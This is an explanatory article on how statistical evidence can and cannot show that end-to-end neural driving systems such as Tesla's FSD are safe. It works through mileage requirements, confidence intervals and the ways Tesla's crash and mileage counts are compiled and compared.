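# Statistical safety arguments for end-to-end neural driving systems

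## End-to-end driving systems and what a safety argument must show

An end-to-end driving system is software that drives a car using one neural network, or several trained jointly, to turn sensor data into a planned path with few or no hand-written driving rules. Tesla sells one as FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, and recently renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It steers, accelerates and brakes on highways and city streets while the person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when needed. Wayve, a London company, supplies carmakers with another system, the AI Driver.

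An end-to-end driving system has hardly any explicit rules, so nobody can establish that it is safe by reading them. Developers instead argue from statistics, such as miles driven, crashes per mile and how often drivers step in.

### From camera images to a path

Older self-driving software divides the work among modules. A perception module finds the cars, people and lane markings in the sensor data, a prediction module estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds, a planning module picks a path, and a control module turns that path into steering and braking. Engineers decide what passes from one module to the next and write many of the planning rules by hand. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) say in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that this design is easy to debug because engineers can repair or replace one module at a time. It has trouble with situations that its engineers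 did not anticipate. Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, a paper from Wayve, give the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, who may not fit any of the hand-made categories.

An end-to-end system removes most of those fixed handovers. FSD (Supervised) takes in images from eight cameras, each image being a large array of numbers. The network combines the images with the car's own motion and the route from the navigation system. The route is necessary because the same view of a junction can call for a left turn on one trip and a right turn on another. The network passes these inputs through many layers of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The output is typically a path, meaning a series of positions for the car over the next few seconds, though some networks produce steering and acceleration commands directly. The calculation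 repeats many times a second.

The weights come from examples of human driving. For each recorded clip the network computes a path, and the training program compares it with the path that the human driver took. The program then works out which small change to every weight would have brought the two closer, and makes that change. In its simplest form, training looks for the weights *w* that minimise the average, over millions of clips, of

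‖f_w(x) − y‖²

where x is the sensor data and route, f_w(x) is the network's path and y is the human's. This is imitation learning. In a modular system the corrections stop at the boundary of each module; at Tesla they flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, put it in remarks quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

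That formula does not include crashes. Training rewards the network for resembling human drivers, but this resemblance can break down once the network is driving. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how a small deviation puts the car in a position that is rare in recordings of human driving, where the network's next path is likely to be worse, so errors compound. A network can therefore match recorded human drives closely and still be unable to recover from its own mistakes. A safety argument needs evidence from the system actually driving, either on roads or in a simulator realistic enough to substitute for them.

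Developers commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning, which trains the network on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, using a numerical reward for wide safety margins and smooth driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this can make a system outperform human drivers, but only if the reward is well designed and the simulation is realistic enough for the improvement to carry over to real roads.

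### What Tesla and Wayve mean by "end-to-end"

Tesla adopted the design with version 12 of FSD, which began to reach customers in January 2024. In the release note, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, the company described "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" that replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. In a demonstration covered by InsideEVs, a Model S running version 12 slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the line, and Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5 percent of human drivers come to a full stop. Because the network had learned this behaviour from examples, engineers could not look up a rule for stop signs and correct it, as they could have with hand-written software.

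Tesla's release note for version 12 described a change to city-street driving only, although Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the version replaced the entire driving stack. Fortune (2025) dates the switch to a fully end-to-end network to the end of September 2024. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence dashboard that the company published in 2026 to support European approval of FSD (Supervised), shows that highways accounted for 69 percent of the system's North American miles in the second quarter of 2024 among cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. Older code therefore probably controlled the cars for most of that quarter's "version 12 era" miles.

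Wayve has promoted learned driving since 2017 and calls it AV2.0, in contrast to AV1.0, which uses separate modules and detailed maps. Hawke and colleagues specified that this does not mean connecting a network directly to the steering and brakes, since conventional control software still follows a planned path very well. Wayve's AI Driver also has some internal structure. Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that it produces a safety map of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths through it. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* mentions a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram, but its author could find no details about it.

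Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now also trains its three large modules jointly. Its researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and doesn't specify its architecture. Guan and colleagues take much the same view. An end-to-end network may well produce outputs that engineers can check, such as a list of nearby objects or a map of which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. These outputs help engineers find out why something went wrong, but they don't show that the car will act safely, since a network can locate a cyclist correctly and still plan a path that passes too close.

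### Why inspection and proof fall short

Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, thinks the "black box" complaint is out of date because researchers now have good tools for studying what networks do. But in the interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he also called it naive to expect a single line of code to explain each action of a complex intelligent machine. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Nissan, a Wayve customer, is still uneasy, telling Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

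The other route would be mathematical proof. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, show how this works on small networks. They rendered the same stretch of simulated road in clear weather and again in fog, at night or under a low sun, and treated every blend of the clear and degraded images as a possible input. A technique called bound propagation carries this whole range of inputs through the network's layers and computes a range that must contain the steering output. If that range stays within a safe limit, every blend is safe, including those never tested. They derived the limit from the 67 centimetres between the side of a centred car and the edge of its lane. One network steered worst at an intermediate strength of the disturbance, and a check of only the rendered conditions would have passed it.

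But their networks had between about 5,000 and 102,000 computing units, controlled only the steering, and drove at a constant 20 miles per hour. The researchers kept them small on purpose because larger networks require more computation to verify. NVIDIA's Alpamayo, an openly released driving model, has on the order of 10 billion weights. Units and weights are not directly comparable, but Alpamayo is clearly far larger. Faster computers would solve only part of the problem, because a proof covers only the inputs that somebody has described mathematically, and nobody has such a description for every way a child might run out between parked cars.

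A safety argument must therefore rely on evidence from driving. Hawke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that scalable safety arguments would rest on a large and changing body of empirical evidence. Tesla now tells regulators that its network selects a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization", which the company considers incompatible with rules written for deterministic systems.

### Who is responsible: the SAE levels

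Interpreting a crash record requires knowing whether the human or the system was supposed to be driving. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation, sorts systems into six levels by the roles of the human and the system.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over when the system cannot continue | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
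| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The manufacturer assigns a system's automation level based on how it designed the system to be used. SAE International states that no set of tests can conclusively establish the level, and that a higher level does not mean better technology. A prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver sits behind the wheel. FSD (Supervised) is Level 2, however well it drives, because Tesla designed it for a driver who supervises. Its crash record therefore reflects both the network's driving and the driver's supervision.

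### The safety case and some statistics

A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a driver-assistance system is acceptably safe on highways under supervision. That claim rests on narrower ones about the brakes, the computer, the monitoring of the driver and the crash rate, each with its own support. For supervised systems, Nebot and Berrio Perez want the case to include driver monitoring, the interface and the pattern of interventions. Tesla agrees, and warns in its dashboard against judging FSD (Supervised) on its manoeuvres alone. Because a safety case covers only its stated use, one that relies on an attentive driver no longer applies when there is no driver.

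In the statistical part of the case, an *event* is whatever the analyst counts, such as a crash of a given severity. *Exposure* is the amount of driving during which events are counted, usually measured in miles. The *rate* is events divided by exposure, so a fleet with 10 crashes in 20 million miles has a rate of 0.5 crashes per million miles.

Ten is partly luck, however. If crashes happen independently of one another and at a steady underlying rate, the number of them follows a Poisson distribution: with an expected count of μ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is

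P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With μ = 10, a fleet will have six or fewer crashes about 13 percent of the time by chance. A *confidence interval* starts from the observed count and gives the range of underlying rates that fit it reasonably well. For 10 crashes in 20 million miles, the 95 percent interval is 4.8 to 18.4 expected crashes, or 0.24 to 0.92 per million miles. Suppose human drivers on the same roads crash 0.8 times per million miles. The fleet's rate ratio, its own rate divided by theirs, is 0.63, but the interval for the fleet's rate includes 0.8, so the fleet may be no safer than the human drivers. With 100 crashes in 200 million miles, the rate would still be 0.5, but the interval would shrink to 0.41 to 0.61, clearly below the human rate.

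The interval accounts only for chance. Nothing in the calculation would show whether the company had missed half its crashes or whether one faulty software release had caused a cluster of them.

### The chain of the argument

A statistical safety argument consists of a stated claim, the events and miles counted, a baseline (the drivers and cars used for comparison), and an inference from past driving to future driving. The sentence "the system is safer than a human" specifies none of these, and its meaning depends on how each is defined.

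At Level 2, nobody has observed the network driving ordinary customers' cars without supervision, so the safety claim can only mean that a car *with the system engaged and a person supervising it* is safer than a car that a person drives alone. That may be true even if the network would crash every week without supervision.

If the analyst counts major collisions, Tesla's term for crashes in which an airbag or other non-reversible restraint deploys, "safer" means only "has fewer crashes of that kind". A car can knock down a cyclist without setting off an airbag, and the count would then miss the crash. The choice of miles further limits the claim to the roads and conditions in which people chose to switch the system on. In Tesla's North American data for 2025, 63 percent of FSD (Supervised) miles were on highways, compared with 46 percent of the miles that people drove manually in Teslas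 with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

"A human" can be defined just as loosely. The average for American drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without emergency braking. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that, according to Tesla's published figures, FSD (Supervised) is about 7 times safer than that average, but only 1.7 times safer than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features.

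Finally, the claim must cover future safety, because a buyer or regulator wants to know whether a system will be safer, and records show only that it was. The complete claim might read: "Cars with last year's version engaged and a driver supervising had fewer airbag crashes per mile, on the roads where owners chose to use it, than the same maker's cars under manual control, and next year's version will do at least as well." Everything before the final clause can be checked against the company's records, if it counted properly. The final clause is a forecast, which needs separate reasons to think that the new weights, roads and supervising drivers will be enough like the old ones.

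## How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a crash. Nobody would conclude that its crash rate is zero, so the useful question is how high the true rate could still be. If the true rate is λ crashes per mile, the expected number of crashes is λn, and the Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing none:

P(0) = e^(−λn)

The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives λn = 2.996, so

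upper limit ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the strongest claim that a million crash-free miles can support at 95% confidence is that the crash rate is below 3 per million miles.

In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). Even if "notable" covers every major collision, the upper limit on the rate of such collisions is one per 127,000 miles. Tesla puts the average for American drivers at one per 660,000 miles (Drive Tesla Canada, *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*, 2026). The robotaxi record therefore can't rule out a rate five times the national average.

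### Deaths

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths. Crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet of 55 cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

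After one death, the upper limit on the death rate would be 4.7/n, so the fleet would need 435 million miles to support the same claim.

A clean record over 275 million miles would show only that the death rate is probably no higher than the human one. Estimating the rate itself takes far more driving. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its expected value, so the relative error shrinks slowly as events accumulate. For a margin of error δ, expressed as a fraction of the rate, the miles needed are

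n = (1.96/δ)² / λ

To estimate its death rate to within 20 percent (δ = 0.2), the fleet has to record 96 deaths. If its death rate equals the human one, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many miles.

Most developers want to claim that their system is *better* than human drivers. If the human rate is λ₀ and the system's true rate is λ₁, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

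n = λ₁ × [(z_α + z_β) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

Here z_α = 1.645 gives a 5 percent chance of declaring a system safer than human drivers when it is only as safe, and z_β = 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. A system with 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would need 11 billion miles of testing. Dropping z_β cuts this to 5 billion, but the study would then miss the improvement half the time.

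The number of miles needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement, because the formula squares the gap between the two rates. Demonstrating a 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles, while demonstrating that a system halved the death rate would take about 1.8 billion. The second figure comes from an exact Poisson calculation, since the formula is unreliable when only a few deaths are expected. Kalra and Paddock also point out that fewer miles might be enough if policymakers required only that the cars be no more than slightly worse than human drivers.

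These figures are minimums in one respect, because the formula treats the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If a developer takes decades to collect the miles, its system may have to beat a lower rate by the end, as human drivers get better cars.

### More frequent events

Each mileage requirement is a fixed number of events divided by the baseline rate, so more common events require fewer miles. The number of events is about 3 for the clean record, 96 for the estimate and 124 for the 20 percent improvement. The death and injury rates in the table below are Kalra and Paddock's for all American traffic. The collision rates come from Tesla's dashboard and cover manually driven Teslas with active safety features in North America in 2025.

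| Event | Baseline rate per million miles | Miles with no events to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate that rate within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 0.77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Major collision (airbag crash) | 0.51 | 5.9 million | 190 million | 244 million |
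| Minor collision | 1.55 | 1.9 million | 62 million | 80 million |

Airbag crashes appear rarer than injuries partly because the airbag baseline covers fairly new Teslas, while the injury baseline covers all vehicles on American roads, including motorcycles.

A developer with 100 million miles can therefore draw useful conclusions about minor collisions but almost none about deaths. Inferring a low death rate from a low rate of minor collisions requires separate evidence, because a system could avoid many low-speed bumps and still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a stopped lorry at highway speed.

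### The European engineering fleet

Tesla's case for European approval includes a clean record of this kind. Its engineering fleet drove FSD (Supervised) for 993,940 miles in Europe with no major or minor collision "due to FSD performance". European customers driving their Teslas manually, with active safety features, had 2,229 major and 6,942 minor collisions in 7.83 billion miles between January and October 2025, a combined 1.17 per million miles.

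At the customers' manual driving rate, the engineering fleet would have had an average of 1.16 collisions. The probability of having none is e^(−1.16), or 31 percent. Adjusting for the engineering fleet's larger share of highway miles raises this to about 35 percent. A system that crashed twice as often as the customers would still have had a 10 percent chance of having no collisions. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the engineering fleet's rate is 3.0 collisions per million miles, 2.6 times the customers' manual rate. Tesla would have needed about 2.6 million collision-free miles to bring the limit down to the customers' rate.

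In the same programme, trained operators drove another 1,953,566 miles manually to collect training data, and Tesla lists no collisions for those miles either. At the customers' collision rate, the chance of that was about 10 percent. Professional drivers on planned trips probably crash less than ordinary owners do. If so, the expected number of collisions in the FSD miles was below 1.16, and a count of zero is even weaker evidence about the software. The comparison may also be uneven, because the phrase "due to FSD performance" could exclude crashes that Tesla blamed on other drivers, while the customer figures include crashes regardless of blame.

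A million miles is too few to tell a good system from a mediocre one by counting collisions, so none of this is evidence against FSD.

### The customer fleet

Tesla's customers have driven far more. They passed 10 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Elon Musk had said that safe unsupervised driving would require that many. The total reached 14 billion on August 27, according to *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026), a post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. The last billion took 24 days, a pace at which the fleet covers Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in less than a week.

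At the 2013 American death rate, 14 billion miles of driving would result in about 150 deaths. Manually driven Teslas would probably have had fewer on the same trips, since the national rate includes motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. But the expected number is still large enough for a meaningful comparison, which seemed out of reach in 2016. The obstacle now is that Tesla's collision tables sort crashes by airbag deployment and change of speed but don't list deaths. Comparing death rates would require a count of everyone killed in crashes with FSD engaged, including people outside the Tesla, and a matching count for manual driving.

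Tesla has enough miles to compare rates of airbag crashes. Early in 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles with FSD engaged, according to Drive Tesla Canada. That is 0.19 per million miles, with a 95 percent interval of 0.18 to 0.20. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had more than 16,000 in about 35 billion miles, or 0.46 per million. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide. Another 10 billion miles would narrow the interval but would not make the comparison fairer or the crash count more complete.

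Mileage still matters for narrower claims. On local access roads, such as residential streets, the 2025 data contain 49 major collisions in 82 million FSD miles, and the interval for the collision rate runs from 0.44 to 0.79 per million miles. A claim about residential streets in heavy rain would rest on a small fraction of those miles, and Tesla says it cannot yet split its fleet-wide data by weather.

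Driverless miles are also much scarcer. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles by December 2026, and Waymo's cars had passed 200 million. Tesla did not specify whether its total included supervised driving. Even 200 million miles without a death would leave an upper limit on the death rate of 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate Kalra and Paddock used in their calculation.

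### What the formulas assume

All these calculations assume a constant underlying rate, but the danger changes with every junction. The assumption does little harm if the mixture of roads and conditions stays the same, since that keeps the average rate constant. It becomes a serious problem when somebody applies the average to a different mixture. In North America in 2025, FSD (Supervised) had 0.20 major collisions per million miles overall, but 0.12 on highways, 0.38 on urban collector roads and 0.60 on local access roads. A taxi service that drove 80 percent of its miles on urban collectors and the rest on local roads would have a rate of 0.43, more than double the overall figure, even though the system drove just as well.

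The assumption that crashes are independent is doubtful too, because cars running the same network share its flaws. If the network misreads snow-covered lane markings, the first big snowstorm could cause a cluster of crashes, and billions of miles driven in summer would not have revealed the flaw.

Tesla tested for clustering by comparing the variance of its daily collision counts with their mean, which are equal in a Poisson distribution. For major collisions with FSD engaged, the ratio of variance to mean was between 1.01 and 1.05 on every type of road. For manually driven Teslas with active safety features on highways, it was 3.7, enough to make a confidence interval almost twice as wide, and Tesla switched to a different statistical model for that comparison. FSD's low ratios are weaker evidence against clustering than they appear, because with only about one major highway collision every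 two days, clusters have little chance to show up. If FSD's highway rate had varied from day to day as much as the manual rate did, the expected ratio would still have been only about 1.16.

Repeated tests on the same roads raise a similar difficulty. Tesla reports more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities with no safety-critical event. If the tests were independent, the upper limit on the event rate would be about one per 77,000 tests. But they came from 611 drives over six fixed routes, and after many passes through the same roundabout, another pass adds little information. If each drive counts as one trial, the upper limit is about one event per 200 drives, and it applies only to those routes.

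Finally, the result works as a forecast only if future driving resembles past driving. FSD's 14 billion miles span many versions of the network. On urban collector roads, its major collision rate fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, so an average over both years describes neither year well. A formula that assumes a constant rate can't account for such a change, whether the rate falls or rises.

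### Extreme reliability

Computer scientists had reached the limits of testing long before anyone tried to certify a self-driving car. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that the cost of such systems rarely allowed testing with more than ten copies.

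One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs. Extending the trend suggested that the program would become reliable enough after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would appear less often than the last, and just finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Developers of driving systems face the same slowdown, since fixing common errors leaves rarer ones to find.

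Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion for testing, and found that adding other evidence, such as good engineering practice, still left claims far short of what some applications required. They did not propose a universal numerical limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that many readers thought they had, and said it was absurd to think that the same limits apply to every system. The level of safety a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence it is feasible to collect.

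Cars differ from aircraft on both counts. At 25 miles per hour, the American death rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. That is just inside the range that Butler and Finelli called moderate reliability, and about 2,700 times the failure rate in their aircraft-style example. Tesla also has far more than ten copies. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, reported 1.74 million active subscriptions in October, including people who had bought the software outright. It is therefore feasible to measure a supervised car against human drivers, but not to show aircraft-level reliability. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 14 billion miles is 560 million hours, and even with no failures in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 50 times too high.

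The older argument still mostly holds before release, when a developer has only its own test cars. Tesla got around that limit by selling the system to customers, who took on the risk of the test miles along with other road users. Simulation is another way to accumulate miles, and Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. However, the simulator and the program that marks the results may not be trustworthy, and running more simulated miles does not remove that doubt.

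## Counting crashes and miles

The Poisson formulas take the numbers of crashes and miles as given. For FSD (Supervised), both numbers come from Tesla, which has published them since November 2025 on its Vehicle Safety Report web page. The first edition listed 715 major collisions in North America in more than 3.6 billion miles with the system engaged, or one per 5,109,476 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*. Tesla put the American average at one per 698,781 miles and advertised "7x fewer major collisions".

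### What counts as a crash

Tesla's crash categories follow a federal regulation on event data recorders, which save a few seconds of data around a crash. Under 49 C.F.R. 563.5, an event occurs when an airbag or other non-reversible restraint deploys, or when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla calls a crash major if a restraint deploys and minor if it meets only the speed threshold. That threshold corresponds to an average deceleration of 1.5 g, more than a car's brakes can produce, so an emergency stop does not count as a collision.

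Tesla therefore doesn't have to wait for a driver or a police officer to report a crash. It also counts crashes regardless of blame, so a Tesla hit from behind at a red light goes into the total if its airbags deploy.

However, these triggers measure what happens to the car, and a person on foot hardly slows a car down. Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at speed v hits an 80 kg pedestrian and carries them along. By conservation of momentum, the car's speed falls by

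Δv = v × 80 / (2,000 + 80) ≈ 0.038v

At 50 km/h, which is fast enough to kill, the car loses 1.9 km/h in the crash. Maximum braking would take off about another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds, for a total below 8 km/h. Unless an airbag deploys or the car goes on to hit something else, the crash counts as neither major nor minor. Tesla acknowledges the problem in its notes on method, where it says that federal records of fatal crashes include "certain non-deployment or difficult-to-detect incidents".

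Crash counts also leave out near misses and incidents such as hitting a cat. Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers, who had annotated video used to train the network. Some described clips of Teslas hitting dogs, cats and deer without braking, and of near misses with children. Reuters did not see the videos, so the labelers' accounts can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

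Tesla said it left injuries and deaths out of the report because drivers supply injury reports inconsistently and health privacy laws prevent it from getting other injury records (quoted in Hawkins, *Tesla is getting better about reporting FSD crash data*). Koopman (2025), an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla must already report injuries and deaths to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, and could draw a sample from its own insurance business. Koopman has a good case, because incomplete injury data would justify caveats but would not stop Tesla from publishing the deaths it knows about.

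### The five-second rule

A crash counts against FSD if the system was active at impact or at any time in the five seconds before it. Without this rule, a crash would count as manual driving if the system steered towards a barrier and the driver grabbed the wheel a second before impact. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control.

NHTSA uses 30 seconds in its own reporting rules. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. In an investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to work out when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these crashes, and for more than ten seconds in 19. Dangerous situations therefore often last longer than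 Tesla's five-second window, although these figures don't show when drivers took over. If a driver never took over, the system would still have been active at impact, and Tesla counts such crashes.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how many crashes happen between 5 and 30 seconds after a driver takes over from FSD. A longer window would also include some crashes unrelated to FSD, such as a collision in a car park 25 seconds after the driver switched it off.

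### How Tesla logs miles

Tesla's cars send their mileage to the company electronically, and Tesla sorts it by who was driving and by type of road. According to Teslarati, Tesla said in its earlier Autopilot reports that it used the "available data we receive from the fleet", without identifying individual cars.

Tesla miscounted both crashes and miles in those reports. It stopped publishing them in 2021 and later explained why, according to Not Tesla App's *New Vehicle Safety Report Reveals Teslas Using Autopilot Are 10x Safer*. It had included events in which no restraint deployed, counted some crashes more than once, and found invalid or duplicated mileage records. The extra crashes raised Autopilot's reported crash rate, while the extra miles lowered it. A study covered by The Autopian tested whether Tesla's revised rates could be an average of the old rates for cars with and without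 active safety features. This would require Teslas to have driven at least 6.3 times as far without the features as with them, which is unlikely because the features are on by default and few drivers turn them off.

Tesla's newer documents also contain inconsistencies. In its European evidence dashboard, Tesla gives 120 million miles as the 2025 total for its older cars without active safety features, but the North American table alone adds up to 161 million. For the same number of crashes, the smaller total gives a crash rate about a third higher. The dashboard's 2025 data also seem to end early, probably about a month into the fourth quarter, because manually driven cars with active safety features covered 7.9 billion miles in the third quarter and only 2.8 billion in the fourth. This doesn't distort the crash rate if the crash count stops on the same day.

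### From 2.9 million miles to 5.5 million

When the Vehicle Safety Report first appeared, it gave 2.9 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, and soon afterwards 5.1 million. The software had not improved in the meantime. The lower figure almost certainly covers non-highway roads and the higher one all roads. Koopman's critique uses a highway figure of 8.9 million, and Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a post on a blog critical of Tesla, puts the non-highway share of miles in that edition at 36 percent. Combining the two rates gives

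0.64/8.9 + 0.36/2.9 = 0.196 major collisions per million miles

which is one per 5.1 million miles. Anyone who compares the 2.9 million with the all-roads American average, or the 5.1 million with the non-highway one, gets a meaningless ratio.

The February 2026 edition, which counted 830 major collisions, gave a rate of one per 5.3 million miles with FSD. By July the rate was one per 5.5 million, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one per 2.2 million. For minor collisions, the July figures were one per 1.6 million miles with FSD and one per 717,000 without. The rise from the earlier 5.1 million to 5.5 million is about 8 percent, and chance alone can easily move a count of 715 by 7 percent in either direction, so the rise is weak evidence of better software.

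Tesla's advertised multiple also depends on its estimate for American drivers. Between November and February, FSD's advantage over the American average rose from 7.3 times to 8.0. More than half of that rise came from a drop in the American figure, from 698,781 miles per major collision to about 660,000. By November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions, according to Motorhead.

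Changes in where people use FSD can hide changes in safety or be mistaken for them. Motorhead reports that the non-highway share of miles had reached 42 percent in the October edition. If the rates for each type of road had stayed the same as in the first edition, that shift would have lowered the overall figure from 5.1 to 4.8 million miles.

### Building an American average

No federal agency counts major collisions as Tesla defines them. Tesla therefore divides the Federal Highway Administration's estimate of all miles driven, about 3.3 trillion a year, by the number of vehicles in crashes covered by NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System, nearly 5 million. The system samples police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. The result is one vehicle in such a crash per 660,000 miles.

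Tesla counts one of its own cars only if a restraint deployed, but it counts a vehicle in the US total if any car was towed from the crash. Many such crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Based on Tesla's description of the calculation, the US total also seems to include vehicles that were driven away from a crash in which only the other car was towed.

Reuters asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, to recalculate an earlier Tesla claim that cars using Autopilot or FSD went 10 times as far between crashes as the average driver. Federal data record airbag deployments, so he could count crashes the same way for both groups. The multiple fell to about three, and two other researchers checked his work and agreed. Benedetti said this still did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. One is the difference in vehicle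 age, since the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old and the average Tesla is 4.1.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions. In its notes on method, it defends the sampling system as the closest match in severity, because a broader federal database consists mostly of crashes with property damage only. That is a reason to choose the sampling system over the broader database, but it does not explain why Tesla counted every vehicle in the sampling system rather than only those whose airbags deployed. According to Kirkham (2026), the company presented the same inflated data to European regulators.

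Benedetti's correction may go too far. It implies that the average American vehicle has one airbag crash per roughly 2 million miles (three times 660,000), while Tesla reports one major collision per 855,000 miles for its older cars without active safety features. Those older Teslas would then have more than twice as many serious crashes per mile as the average vehicle. That may be true, but Tesla's major collisions can also include crashes in which only a seat-belt pretensioner fired, which a federal count of airbag crashes would leave out. If that explains part of the gap, FSD's like-for-like multiple in the February figures is between 2.7 and 8.

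Any error in this average affects the rest of the report. Tesla has no federal figure for minor collisions, so it multiplies the American rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars, which is about three. If the major-collision rate is three times too high, the estimated minor-collision rate is also three times too high. The claim of "7x fewer minor collisions" therefore uses no separate evidence about minor collisions among American drivers. Tesla splits the American average into highway and non-highway driving in a similar way.

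One error makes the comparison less favorable to Tesla. The company's notes cite an NHTSA estimate that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage. The federal sample therefore understates the true American crash rate, although police probably hear about most crashes in which a vehicle is towed.

### How much the objections change

Tesla's strongest reply is that the best comparison is between FSD and manual driving within its own fleet, where the sensors and definitions are the same. In February, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 2.4 times as many major collisions per mile as Teslas using FSD. The tow-away problem can't affect that figure because the comparison uses no federal data.

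Koopman raised two objections that could affect the crash count. The first is to the five-second rule. The second is that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Tesla concedes in its report that poor mobile coverage or damaged equipment may prevent it from capturing some events.

The table applies each objection separately to the February figures. Benedetti's factor of three comes from his analysis of the earlier claim. The other percentages are only illustrations, because Tesla has not published the data needed to estimate them.

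| Correction | FSD's advantage over the American average | FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 times | 2.4 times |
| Same airbag test for both groups | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| A longer window adds 25 percent to FSD's crashes | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Tesla never receives data on 5 percent of crashes in either mode | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Police miss 20 percent of American tow-away crashes | 10.0 | 2.4 |

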